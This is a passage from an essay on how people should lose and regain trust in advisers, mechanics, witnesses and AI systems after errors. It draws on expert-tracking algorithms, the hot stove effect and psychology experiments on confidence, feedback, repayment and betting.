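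Charikar describes another version for someone who can follow only one source at a time. The person picks a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and can expect at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes, or about nine in the same example. Cutting weights by a quarter at each error instead of a half changes the limit to 1.15m + 4 ln n. With three sources, this second limit is lower once the best source makes ten or more errors. Larger cuts find a good source sooner but are more likely to penalize it too much for an occasional error.

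The harshest cut reduces a source's weight to zero at its first error. Littlestone and Warmuth note that this is the older Halving Algorithm, which, with n sources, makes at most log₂ n mistakes if one source is perfect. If none is, it eventually eliminates them all. Lecture slides from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, discuss bringing every source back whenever this happens, but point out that this repeatedly discards what the user has learned. With 100 sources, the best of which makes ten errors, the guaranteed maximum is more than 70 mistakes for starting again, compared with 40 for halving a source's weight at each error.

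### When the best source changes

Halving a source's weight after each error works badly when sources change. Suppose the mechanic is wrong about 20 vans that the dealer gets right, which leaves him with about a millionth of the dealer's weight. His garage then hires someone excellent, while the dealer's new staff get everything wrong. The dealer will still decide the vote until he has made 20 errors and their weights are equal.

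*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) addressed this problem by comparing the learner with a more demanding standard. It divides the questions into stretches and compares her results with those she would have had by using the best source in each stretch. Its method, which *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) calls Fixed Share, adds one step to the ordinary update. After each question, it takes a small fraction of every source's weight and divides the total equally among all the sources.

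If the mechanic and the dealer are the only sources and the fraction is 10%, neither can fall below 5% of the total weight. According to lecture notes from the University of Michigan (2013), such a floor makes it easier for a source to recover if it starts predicting well. In this example, the mechanic's share would settle at just under 10% during his bad run, and he would overtake the dealer after three of the dealer's errors instead of more than 20.

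Herbster and Warmuth proved that if the best of n sources changes k times over ℓ questions, the learner's extra loss grows no faster than k log n + k log(ℓ/k). The first term is roughly the loss from finding the new best source after each change, and the second is the loss from not knowing when the changes will come. Doubling the number of sources adds only a fixed amount per change, so keeping a few spare sources does little harm if their predictions are free.

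The drawback is that a bad source that never improves keeps some influence forever. Hu (*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, 2026) argues that no fixed fraction suits every situation, because a large one wastes weight when nothing is changing and a small one makes adjustment too slow when conditions change. Hu trained a program to decide how much weight to restore, when, and to which sources. It had the lowest average extra loss in each of the seven kinds of changing environment Hu simulated, but people who can't run such a program still have to judge for themselves.

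Bousquet and Warmuth suggest giving the shared weight to sources that did well in the past, which helps if the best source keeps alternating within a small group. A manager whose current mechanic starts failing should therefore probably call one who used to be good before trying one who never was.

### The hot stove effect

These methods require the manager to score every source on every van, including those she didn't follow. She can do that with inspection forecasts, because each van's inspection result shows which forecasts were right. But if she stops sending vans to the mechanic, she also stops finding out whether his diagnoses are right.

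People who underrate a source stop using it, so they rarely discover their mistake, while those who overrate a source keep using it and are corrected by further experience. Denrell and March (2001) called this bias the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too.

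Suppose 100 firms each try a mechanic who is right 80% of the time. Each firm gives its mechanic two jobs, then ten more if he gets both right, and otherwise drops him. On average, 64 firms keep their mechanic. Their estimate of how often he is right starts at 100% and falls to about 83% after the ten extra jobs. Of the 36 firms that drop him, 32 saw one error and estimate 50%, while four saw two errors and estimate 0%. These firms never correct their estimates because they don't try him again. The average estimate across all 100 firms is therefore 69%, below the true 80%, even though every firm counted correctly.

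Mistaken trust is easier to correct than mistaken distrust. If a mechanic who is right only half the time gets his first two diagnoses right by luck, the firm will keep using him, and after ten more jobs its estimate of his accuracy will, on average, have fallen from 100% to about 58%.

Using a source less, without dropping it, reduces the bias toward underrating it but doesn't remove it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries something whose results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. She tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they didn't. Learners who do this end up with an estimate of −0.14 on average, and about 59% of them end up below zero. Denrell's formula gives −0.24 if they stop after a bad start and −0.03 if they try five more times, so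 a few extra trials remove most of the bias. Denrell also shows that ideal Bayesian learners have no bias on average, but that under similar conditions most of them still end up with estimates that are too low.

The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment that provides some evidence of this effect in how people judge each other. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how many strangers were trustworthy. Those who learned what every stranger would have done were less cynical than those who found out only about the strangers they had trusted. The experiment concerned honesty with money, not the accuracy of advice.

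Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another explanation, that people underestimate others because misplaced trust is the more harmful mistake. But the risk of greater harm is a reason to demand better odds before relying on someone, not to misjudge those odds. A manager who needs a mechanic to be right 95% of the time can turn down one who is right 80% of the time without believing that he is right only half the time.

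### How and when to try again

The best way to correct mistaken distrust is to keep learning about a source without depending on it. Ordinary use is a poor way to do this because feedback may come late or never, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out about language models. A retest should therefore use questions whose answers the user already knows. The manager could describe ten vans that another garage has repaired and ask the mechanic what was wrong with each.

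The test questions should be new ones of the kind he used to get wrong, because he may have learned the old answers without getting better at diagnosis. She shouldn't tell him it's a test if she can avoid it, because he may then take more care than usual.

After three errors in ten diagnoses, the manager thought there was an 86% chance that the mechanic was bad. If he now gets all ten test questions right, that chance falls to 23%, assuming his reliability hasn't changed. If he has replaced his faulty scanner, she might give the old record less weight and start from even odds, and ten right answers would then lower the chance to about 5%. A good mechanic gets all ten right only 60% of the time, compared with 3% for a bad one, so a single error should lead to more questions rather than a second dismissal.

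She should test him again when the chance that he is worth using, multiplied by what she would gain from going back to him, is greater than the cost of the test. Suppose a good mechanic would save her £10 a van compared with her current garage, she has 200 vans to repair in the next year, and ten test questions cost £30 of her time. She would save £2,000 if he were good again, so the test is worth running once the chance of that exceeds 1.5%. If he has just failed a test and has about a 0.5% chance of improving each month, she should wait at least three months. If he fails several times, she should wait longer before the next test, since he is probably less likely to improve than she thought.

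A source should be tested again sooner if there is news that it has changed. A new scanner, new staff or, for an assistant, a new version might immediately raise the chance of improvement from 1% to 30%. A source's own claim that it has improved is also a good reason to test it, but the claim shouldn't be believed without the test.

If the mechanic passes, the manager should start him on vans where a mistake would do little harm. She should check all his diagnoses at first, then fewer as his new record grows. People often restore trust slowly after errors, as a later section describes, but she can use his results to decide how quickly to reduce the checks.

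### When a clean break is better

There are two good arguments against gradual withdrawal. One is that people relapse. The manager may intend to check every diagnosis, but on a busy day the mechanic sounds certain and she accepts one without checking. The other is that partial reliance takes attention, because she has to remember what she can trust him about and keep his record up to date.

We can calculate how often she can lapse into skipping checks before the dealer becomes the better choice. With the original costs, the mechanic who is right 73% of the time is worth about £39 a van if she checks every diagnosis and about £11 if she checks none, while the dealer is worth £20. She could therefore skip two checks in three and still do slightly better than with the dealer. But if a wrong diagnosis costs £2,000, the mechanic becomes worse than the dealer once she skips more than about one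 check in 28. Most people intend to skip none, so she should go by how many checks she has actually skipped.

Keeping the mechanic and checking everything gains her £19 a van over the dealer, after the cost of the checks. If the attention needed to keep track of him is worth more to her than that, she should drop him. Dropping a source is more likely to make sense for someone with many minor ones. A reader with 40 newsletters can't keep a separate policy for each, and would do better to cancel the bad ones.

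Stopping at once is also better when the user can't catch the errors and other people suffer from them. It would have been wrong to let Charles Smith continue with fewer autopsies or a little more supervision, since he had already misled his superiors.

Denrell and March warn that guarding against rejecting good options too early also makes you keep bad ones longer. Tests with known answers avoid most of this problem, because no real work depends on them. The manager can stop using the mechanic today, schedule a test for three months from now, and reconsider him sooner only if she hears that something has changed.

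## Do people withdraw trust when they should?

The manager keeps a record of the mechanic's diagnoses and knows how many errors should make her drop him. Most people judge their doctors, newspapers and apps less carefully, by a general impression of who has been right. To test how well such impressions work, psychologists invent a source, decide how confident and how accurate it will be, and watch how people respond to its errors. Because they set the source's record, we can compare what participants did with what the record justified.

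### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* reports two experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues, in which a mistake hurt confident witnesses more than hesitant ones. Jarrett (2007) describes both in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions the witness made a mistake, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident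 one who didn't.

In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible.

Participants were right to penalize the confident witness more, because an error counts more against a source that was surer of the claim. Whether the penalty was the right size is harder to judge, because "absolutely sure" isn't a number and each witness made only one mistake. The first experiment also had only about 12 students per version of the transcript.

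For *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses. They proposed that people at first assume a confident person is likely to be right, and drop the assumption when they get evidence about how well that person's confidence matches the facts. In her 2011 dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, Tenney found the same pattern in interviews and called the starting assumption the "presumption of calibration". The assumption is sensible if the confident people one meets are right more often than the hesitant ones.

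### When the witness had good reason to be sure

A witness can make a confident error without being a bad judge of what he knows. In the 2008 experiments, people forgave a confident error when the witness turned out to have had good reason for his claim. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) repeated this test online with 108 people and added a second experiment, with 109 people, about witnesses who were right by luck.

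Both experiments used two witnesses to a car accident who identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and one not. In the first experiment, participants learned that both witnesses had picked the wrong man, and then that the real passenger was his identical twin. In the second, participants learned that both had picked the right man, and then that the passenger's back had been turned the whole time, so neither could have seen his face. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 at every stage.

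| | Before any feedback | After learning whether he was right | After learning what he could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong because of the twin:** confident witness | 4.38 | 2.67 | 4.07 |
| Unsure witness | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| **Right by luck:** confident witness | 4.42 | 4.79 | 3.43 |
| Unsure witness | 4.03 | 4.10 | 3.94 |

In the first experiment, when participants had to choose which witness to believe, 63% initially chose the confident one. This fell to 22% after they learned of his error and returned to 63% after they heard about the twin. In the second experiment, the share choosing the confident witness rose from 65% to 74% when he proved right, then fell to 49% when participants learned that he had been guessing.

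These participants did better than someone who only counts errors, who would mark the witness fooled by a twin as wrong and the lucky guesser as right. The first witness's error is weak evidence about his other claims, because few people have an identical twin who is friends with the same driver. The lucky guesser was certain about a face he hadn't seen, and he may well do the same again.

However, the participants had no reason to doubt the explanation, because it came from the researchers. They might have doubted it if the witness had given it.

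### When people have to pay for feedback

In all these experiments, participants learned without any effort who had been wrong. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens when that information is missing or costs something. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then gave a guess, and participants could revise their own. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, by 20 to 40 pounds.

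In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They gave the lowest credibility rating to advisers who had been confident and wrong (2.23). The average rating was 2.84 for advisers who had been hesitant and wrong, 3.67 for those who had been hesitant and right, and 4.00 for those who had been confident and right.

Participants then saw five more photographs, this time without feedback, and the adviser no longer said how confident he was. They moved their guesses 84% of the way toward the advice if the adviser had been right before, and 54% of the way if he had been wrong. His earlier confidence made no significant difference. People can therefore think much worse of a confident adviser than of a hesitant one and still follow both about equally.

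Moving halfway toward an adviser who had been wrong five times out of five was reasonable if the participants' own guesses were off by about as much, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The advice on the last five photographs was always right, so they would have done best to follow it completely, but they were no longer getting feedback and had no way of knowing that the adviser had improved.

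The second study gave 377 people five photographs each and varied the feedback. When feedback was free, the results were similar to the first study's. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way toward confident advice and 60% of the way toward hesitant advice. They also rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones (3.54 versus 3.20). Whether the advice was right had no effect, since participants couldn't tell.

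The remaining participants could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn from it. Only 44% ever did. Out of five chances, those with a hesitant adviser bought feedback 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident adviser only 0.63 times. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way toward confident advice and 42% of the way toward hesitant advice. Those who bought some moved 67% of the way toward confident advice and 68% toward hesitant advice. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so some of that difference may come from the kind of person who buys it.

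It isn't obvious that more people should have paid that price for feedback. Feedback was most useful on the first photograph, when participants had four more guesses to improve, and nearly useless on the last. But participants checked the confident advisers less even though they followed their advice more, so an error they missed would do more harm. The manager can avoid this mistake by choosing at random which diagnoses to check, before she hears how sure the mechanic sounds.

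### Buying advice from the most confident seller

People can also choose a confident source over a better one. Don Moore, who worked on the study with Sah, ran an experiment in which volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights and bought advice from other volunteers. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely explains that each adviser gave percentages, such as a 70% chance that the person weighed 170 to 179 pounds. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a 2009 blog post that reproduces a *New Scientist* report, reports that in each of eight rounds, buyers chose among four advisers after seeing how confident each one was, but not which weights they had picked.

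In a game where advisers sold advice over several rounds, the more confident advisers sold more from the start. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers.

Advice that becomes more precise without becoming more accurate is less well calibrated, but it continues to sell. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, a 2011 paper by Joseph Radzevick and Moore, reports that advisers were overconfident both when they competed and when each was paired with one customer. Overconfidence helped them sell in both cases, but competition made it worse, even when some advisers were better than others. A buyer who sees an adviser become more certain over time should ask whether that is because the adviser has learned something or just because the adviser is losing customers.

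Buyers had some reason to prefer confident advisers. Moore pointed out that people give narrower answers on subjects they know well, so the most confident adviser is often the best. Their mistake was giving confidence too much weight after they had seen some of the advisers' results.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored higher tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation allowed certainty. Advisers could also look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one forecast to the next. Varied confidence is useful to the listener if the answers given with less confidence are the ones that turn out wrong, but an adviser could vary it just to look thoughtful.

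### A good reputation is easier to lose than to gain

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisers' reputations change. Three of their studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, which suggests an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than they can gain one.

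It can be correct to lose more trust after an error than you gain after a correct answer. The manager, for example, needed about six correct diagnoses to cancel out one error. People overreact only if an error lowers their trust more than a calculation like hers would justify.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people give advice less weight than their own opinions. In most experiments of this kind, participants would earn more if they gave advice more weight. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends them by arguing that they bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too much can do serious harm. A salesman might have a reason to cheat them, for example, although an adviser in an experiment does not. This explains why people start out cautious, but it is less convincing when they stay cautious after seeing the results of many pieces of advice.

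### Giving up on a machine, or not noticing that it failed

People can lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, according to five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither, then chose whose next forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

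People who leave an algorithm for a less accurate human forecaster misjudge the alternative, because they will get more errors. The person might learn from an error that the algorithm would repeat, but this is a reason to switch only if the person improves enough to overtake the algorithm.

People who haven't seen a machine fail may trust it more than they trust a person. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Some people also keep relying on a machine after a serious failure. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants kept relying on an automatic engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. In the logic-puzzle study described earlier, Fregosi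 and colleagues found that people tended to follow an AI's wrong advice when it sounded confident.

Differences in how people use the machines help reconcile these findings. Dietvorst's participants had watched the forecasts and results, and they could switch to the person without giving anything up. People usually use a monitor so they can attend to something else, which they would have to stop doing to take over the monitoring. They can therefore trust a machine too little when they are studying its errors and too much when it runs in the background.

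### Sixty bets on an AI's answers

The most detailed evidence on how trust in a machine falls and recovers comes from a betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. The researchers told participants they were evaluating a question-answering system, but the system was simulated. On each trial, a participant saw a question, the system's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet between 0 and 10 cents on that decision. The participant then won or lost the bet and learned whether the system had been right. The questions had fictional premises because, when the researchers tried real trivia, some participants looked up the answers to win more money.

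Each participant completed 60 trials. The control group saw only answers whose confidence was a good guide to whether they were right. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers at 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more good ones. The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents. The drop was 1.4 cents in a second analysis, which compared participants' bets with their own earlier bets.

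Participants who had seen the confident errors judged the system correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group. Most of that gap probably comes from the five misleading answers themselves, since in a later comparison people who had seen five errors were right 86% to 90% of the time afterwards. But the errors still reduced participants' winnings, which grew by 4.0 cents a trial from the 15th trial on, compared with 5.2 cents for the control group.

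A third group saw five correct answers given with low confidence instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell less, but their winnings grew by only 4.2 cents a trial. The system's low confidence in correct answers therefore cost participants almost as much money as its confident errors did.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The table gives average bets and the share of correct judgments up to the 40th trial and after it, as well as how fast winnings grew from the 19th trial on.

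| Confident errors | Bet up to trial 40 | Bet after trial 40 | Correct up to trial 40 | Correct after trial 40 | Winnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

People who saw one confident error bet slightly less than those who saw none, but the drop in their own bets was small enough to be due to chance. Bets fell further with three errors and again with five, then levelled off, though winnings mostly kept falling. From the 19th trial on, participants earned $2.07 in total if they had seen no errors, $1.58 if they had seen five and $1.18 if they had seen nine.

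People who saw nine errors lost money mainly because they misjudged the system. They bet about as much as those who saw five, but up to the 40th trial they were right only 72% of the time. They may have learned that a confident answer was probably wrong, then bet against confident answers that were right. Bet size is also a flawed measure of trust, because someone who is certain that the system is wrong can place a large bet, such as 10 cents, against it.

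Distrust also spread from one type of question to another. In another version, participants saw both trivia and mathematics questions, but the confident errors occurred in only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. The second drop was a little over half the size of the first, which is close to how much the manager's electrical findings lowered her trust in the mechanic's brake work. Her figures depended on her starting assumptions, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the participants adjusted their trust correctly. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that some AI products send different questions to different models, so errors by one model may be weak evidence about another.

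### Did the participants overreact?

The participants didn't know how the researchers had programmed the system, but they learned the result of every trial. In the first ten trials, a participant would typically have seen two or three answers given with at least 70% confidence, all of them right. The next five answers were also that confident, but they were wrong. Before the 16th trial, then, about two thirds of the answers at that confidence level had been wrong, so participants had good reason to doubt the next one.

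After that, about a quarter of the answers were given with at least 70% confidence, and all of them were right. A single tally for the whole experiment would have ended at about 14 right and five wrong, or 74% right. Starting a new tally after the bad run, with the Beta(1,1) prior from earlier, would have given about a 93% chance that the next confident answer was right. Participants couldn't be sure that the bad run was over, so a sensible estimate at the end was probably between the two.

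Participants had much less reason to doubt answers given with 55% to 70% confidence, which were right throughout the experiment. The best response to the five errors was to distrust high-confidence answers for a while and keep betting on the 55% to 70% ones.

Slow recovery was therefore only partly justified. After the 40th trial, people who had seen five errors were judging the system correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as the control group. They could have known from their own results that they had relearned when to believe the system, yet they bet 5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8. The smaller bets cost them about 1.2 cents a trial.

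Even the control group was too cautious, if the aim was to win as much as possible. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains 80% of the bet on average, so always betting the full 10 cents would have earned the most, an average of 8 cents a trial. Few people bet only to maximize their average winnings, and Dhuliawala and colleagues mention earlier research showing that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

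All this happened within a few minutes, and participants got immediate feedback and knew that researchers were watching. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Longer gaps could also slow recovery, because people would see fewer right answers in a week than these participants saw in a minute.

### Late errors and serious errors

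If someone judges a source by its whole record, it shouldn't matter whether an error came first or last. Freel and colleagues tested this with 364 people who worked with a simulated image classifier. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. Everyone saw 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image as a threat, at the beginning, the end or a random point. A separate group had rated the possible mistakes as severe or mild.

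Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Participants who saw the mistake last had no later results to restore their trust, but one who saw it first wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

A late error should count for more if the source might have changed. Suppose a listener starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, and each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth. After 13 right answers and then an error, the next answer has a 79% chance of being right. After an error and then 13 right answers, the chance is 87%. If earlier results keep their full weight, it is about 88% in either order. A modest drop in trust after a late error is therefore reasonable, but only if the listener has reason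 to think the source is less stable than it looks.

The severity of an error is evidence of how much harm another error could do, not of how likely one is, so it is a reason to check more. Many participants wanted a person to review the classifier's decisions, which is a better response to a severe error than ignoring the classifier or just trusting it less.

The effects were small, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. A severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points among the military operators, compared with seeing no error. Among the moderators the drop was 0.55, which Freel and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. When they left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was also not statistically significant. They also cite robot experiments with conflicting results. In one, a failure at the end of a task reduced trust the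 most, while in another, severe errors reduced it more at the start.

If people do remember endings best, a company can exploit this. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends on a success. The user would leave with a better impression of the system, even though it was no more accurate.

### Too little, too much or too late

People are most likely to keep too much trust in a source when nobody shows them its errors. Like the participants who got no feedback in Sah and colleagues' study, the juries that heard Charles Smith did not know how often he was wrong. The witness experiments suggest that they would have judged him more harshly if they had known. A better record of experts' mistakes would therefore have helped them more than advice to be sceptical, which might also have led them to doubt experts who were right.

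When people do see the errors, they are more likely to withdraw too much trust, especially if they compare the source with perfection instead of with what they would use instead. Dietvorst's participants did this when they stopped using the better forecaster. The manager would do the same if she sacked a mechanic for making three errors and took her vans to a garage that makes four.

People can also withdraw trust too late because they rarely check sources that sound sure. In Sah and colleagues' study, participants bought feedback on a confident adviser about one time in eight. Wald's test needs ten to fifteen checked diagnoses. If the manager checked one diagnosis in eight, a bad mechanic would see between 80 and 120 vans, and misdiagnose 24 to 36 of them, before she had enough evidence to dismiss him. If she checked nearly one in three, as participants did with hesitant advisers, he would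 see only about 30 to 50 vans and misdiagnose 9 to 14.

People can also be slow to trust again. If the manager has been checking the mechanic's diagnoses since his bad run and has found 19 of the last 20 right, her unease is out of date. She should start checking less, even if she still remembers the three vans that came back.

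## What can a source offer to make good its errors?

The mechanic might offer the manager £120 to cover her loss on the last van he got wrong, or £10 for her time each time she has to check a diagnosis while she doubts him. He might also promise her £900 if his next big diagnosis is wrong, which would show how sure he is of it. Only this promise is evidence about whether that diagnosis will be right, and only if he knows how good he is.

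### Paying back the loss

Whether a refund restores trust seems to depend on what went wrong. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015), in *Is Trust for Sale?*, had 127 Americans read about someone who cost another person $100 through either lack of skill or dishonesty. The culprit then repaid nothing, $100 or $150, and participants rated their trust in the culprit from 1 to 7.

| | Paid nothing | Paid $100 | Paid $150 |
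|---|---|---|---|
| **Lack of skill** | 2.95 | 5.03 | 5.42 |
| **Dishonesty** | 1.37 | 1.93 | 1.84 |

After a failure of skill, full repayment raised trust by about two points, and an extra $50 did not reliably raise it further. After dishonesty, neither payment made a statistically significant difference, though with about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

In a second experiment, 137 Belgian students watched a player solve puzzles, first for his own pay and then for a partner's. The incompetent player did badly both times. The dishonest one solved every puzzle for himself but only a few for his partner, then blamed poor skill. In both cases the partner ended up €3 short, and the player then repaid nothing, €3 or €9. The students then chose which of the two players to work with on another task. When the incompetent player repaid €3, the odds that a student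 chose him were about five times as high as when he repaid nothing. Repayment did not improve the dishonest player's odds of being chosen.

The students knew that the new task needed no mathematics, so they could reasonably choose a decent partner who was bad at puzzles. His repayment showed that he cared about treating people fairly, but it gave them no reason to think he would solve the next puzzle. The manager's question about her mechanic is also about ability.

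Haesevoets and colleagues explain the difference between the two failures by what each one reveals. Competent people sometimes perform badly, but people believe that only dishonest people cheat. In the terms used earlier, a lie has a higher likelihood ratio than a mistake. If honest people cheat 1% of the time and dishonest people 30%, one instance of cheating multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 30. A refund does little to lower those odds, because either kind of person might pay it.

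Refunds had better results in other experiments. *In Money We Trust?* (Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk, 2011) studied people who had been short-changed themselves. In one experiment, a partner gave five chips to each participant, who then discovered that the partner had started with 20. The partner later handed over four, five or six more. Trust rose in every group, including the one whose partner had lied about how many chips there were. Six chips restored more trust than five (a rise of 2.44 points against 1.45 on a seven-point scale), but only when the partner's intentions were unclear. When the partner had lied, or had openly announced the unfair split, the sixth chip made no reliable difference.

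A refund from a liar may have worked better here because these participants got the chips themselves, while those in the 2015 experiments were onlookers. But every group in this experiment received something, so part of the rise might have happened without any payment.

Paying victims more than they lost is a poor investment overall. *More Money, More Trust?* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2014) reports an experiment with 115 people in which victims who got back more than they had lost trusted the culprit less than those repaid exactly. *On the Psychology of Financial Compensations to Restore Fairness Transgressions* (Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk, 2010) reports that in a trust game, larger payments increased trust only when the culprit made them voluntarily. This is reasonable, because a court-ordered payment is weak evidence of the payer's intentions.

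### Apologies and denials

Apologies also work better after incompetence than after dishonesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked people to act as managers and judge a job applicant from a videotaped interview. The applicant was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job, either from ignorance or on purpose. An apology repaired more trust than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but less when the accusation was deliberate misfiling. Kurt Dirks, who worked on the study, said in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people weigh a breach of integrity more heavily than any later show of repentance.

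According to *Denial and Empathy*, later research found that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation of dishonesty was a poor way to regain trust, as was apologizing.

These results are more useful to someone accused of lying than to the person deciding whether to believe the accused. If denial works best after a deliberate wrong, guilty people have a reason to deny it, though Haesevoets and colleagues note that denial is very risky if the truth comes out later. A listener should give a denial little weight unless she can check it. An apology for incompetence at least admits the error, so she can add it to the track record without a dispute. The apology becomes evidence about future claims if it comes with a cause she can verify, for example through a receipt for a new scanner.

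### Betting on the next claim

Suppose the mechanic says a lorry needs a new engine and offers the manager a bet in which the mechanic gains £100 if he is right and loses £900 if he is wrong. If his chance of being right is p, his average gain in pounds is 100p − 900(1 − p), or 1,000p − 900. On average, he breaks even when p is 90%, gains £50 when it is 95%, and loses £200 when it is 70%. In general, a bet breaks even when the chance of being right equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

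If the mechanic has nothing else to gain from the bet, offering it shows that he thinks he is at least 90% likely to be right. A mechanic who was unsure could still claim to be confident, but he would expect to lose money on the bet.

How much the manager learns from the bet depends on what bad mechanics believe about themselves. She initially thought that 20% of mechanics were bad. If every good mechanic and half of the bad ones would take the bet, a mechanic who accepts has an 11% chance of being bad. If all the bad ones know their limits and refuse, that chance falls to zero. If they all sincerely believe they are right 95% of the time and accept, it stays at 20%. She can therefore use a bet to catch a bluffer but not someone who sincerely overrates himself, and many confident errors come from people with that sincere but mistaken belief.

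Repeated bets work better, because the source learns from its losses. A mechanic who is right seven times in ten loses £2,000 over ten such bets. He may never admit he is overconfident, but he will probably stop betting.

A warranty can make a seller's price reflect how often its work fails. Suppose a garage promises to redo any failed repair for free, and redoing one costs it £300. A garage that fails on 5% of jobs expects to pay £15 a job for this promise, while one that fails on 30% expects to pay £90. The worse garage has to charge £75 more or lose money. Customers can then compare the two prices without understanding car repair, provided both garages know their failure rates and will still be in business when a repair fails.

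A deposit guards against a source not paying. If the manager thinks there is only an even chance of collecting the £900, the mechanic may think so too, in which case he breaks even on the bet at about 82% confidence. If a third party holds the £900 until the result is known, his break-even point returns to 90%.

### When a stake proves little

Stakes are weak evidence when the source gains from being believed. If the mechanic earns £400 in commission on every engine he sells, right or wrong, he breaks even on the bet with only a 50% chance of being right. With a commission of £900, he would take the bet even if he knew he was wrong. The same applies to a rich company that guarantees its product as a form of advertising. A stake is stronger evidence the larger it is compared with everything the source gains from making the claim.

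Sources with little money have the opposite problem. A mechanic with £1,000 in savings might sensibly refuse a bet that he has a 95% chance of winning, because one loss would take nearly all of it. His refusal isn't good evidence that he doubts himself. Smaller stakes at the same odds, such as £9 against £1, would be a fairer test of his confidence.

Someone also has to be able to tell who won the bet. Once the old engine has been scrapped and replaced, nobody may ever know whether a £50 part would have fixed it. If only a third of the mechanic's errors come to light and the rest count as correct, he breaks even by being right 70% of the time, so a bad mechanic can bet without expecting to lose money. Predictions about the distant future and vague claims such as "this engine is on its way out" are even harder to settle.

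If the source chooses which claims to bet on, it will choose the ones it is sure of. Its bets are then useful evidence about those claims but not much evidence about the others, so the manager should pick some of the diagnoses herself.

### Paying for attention

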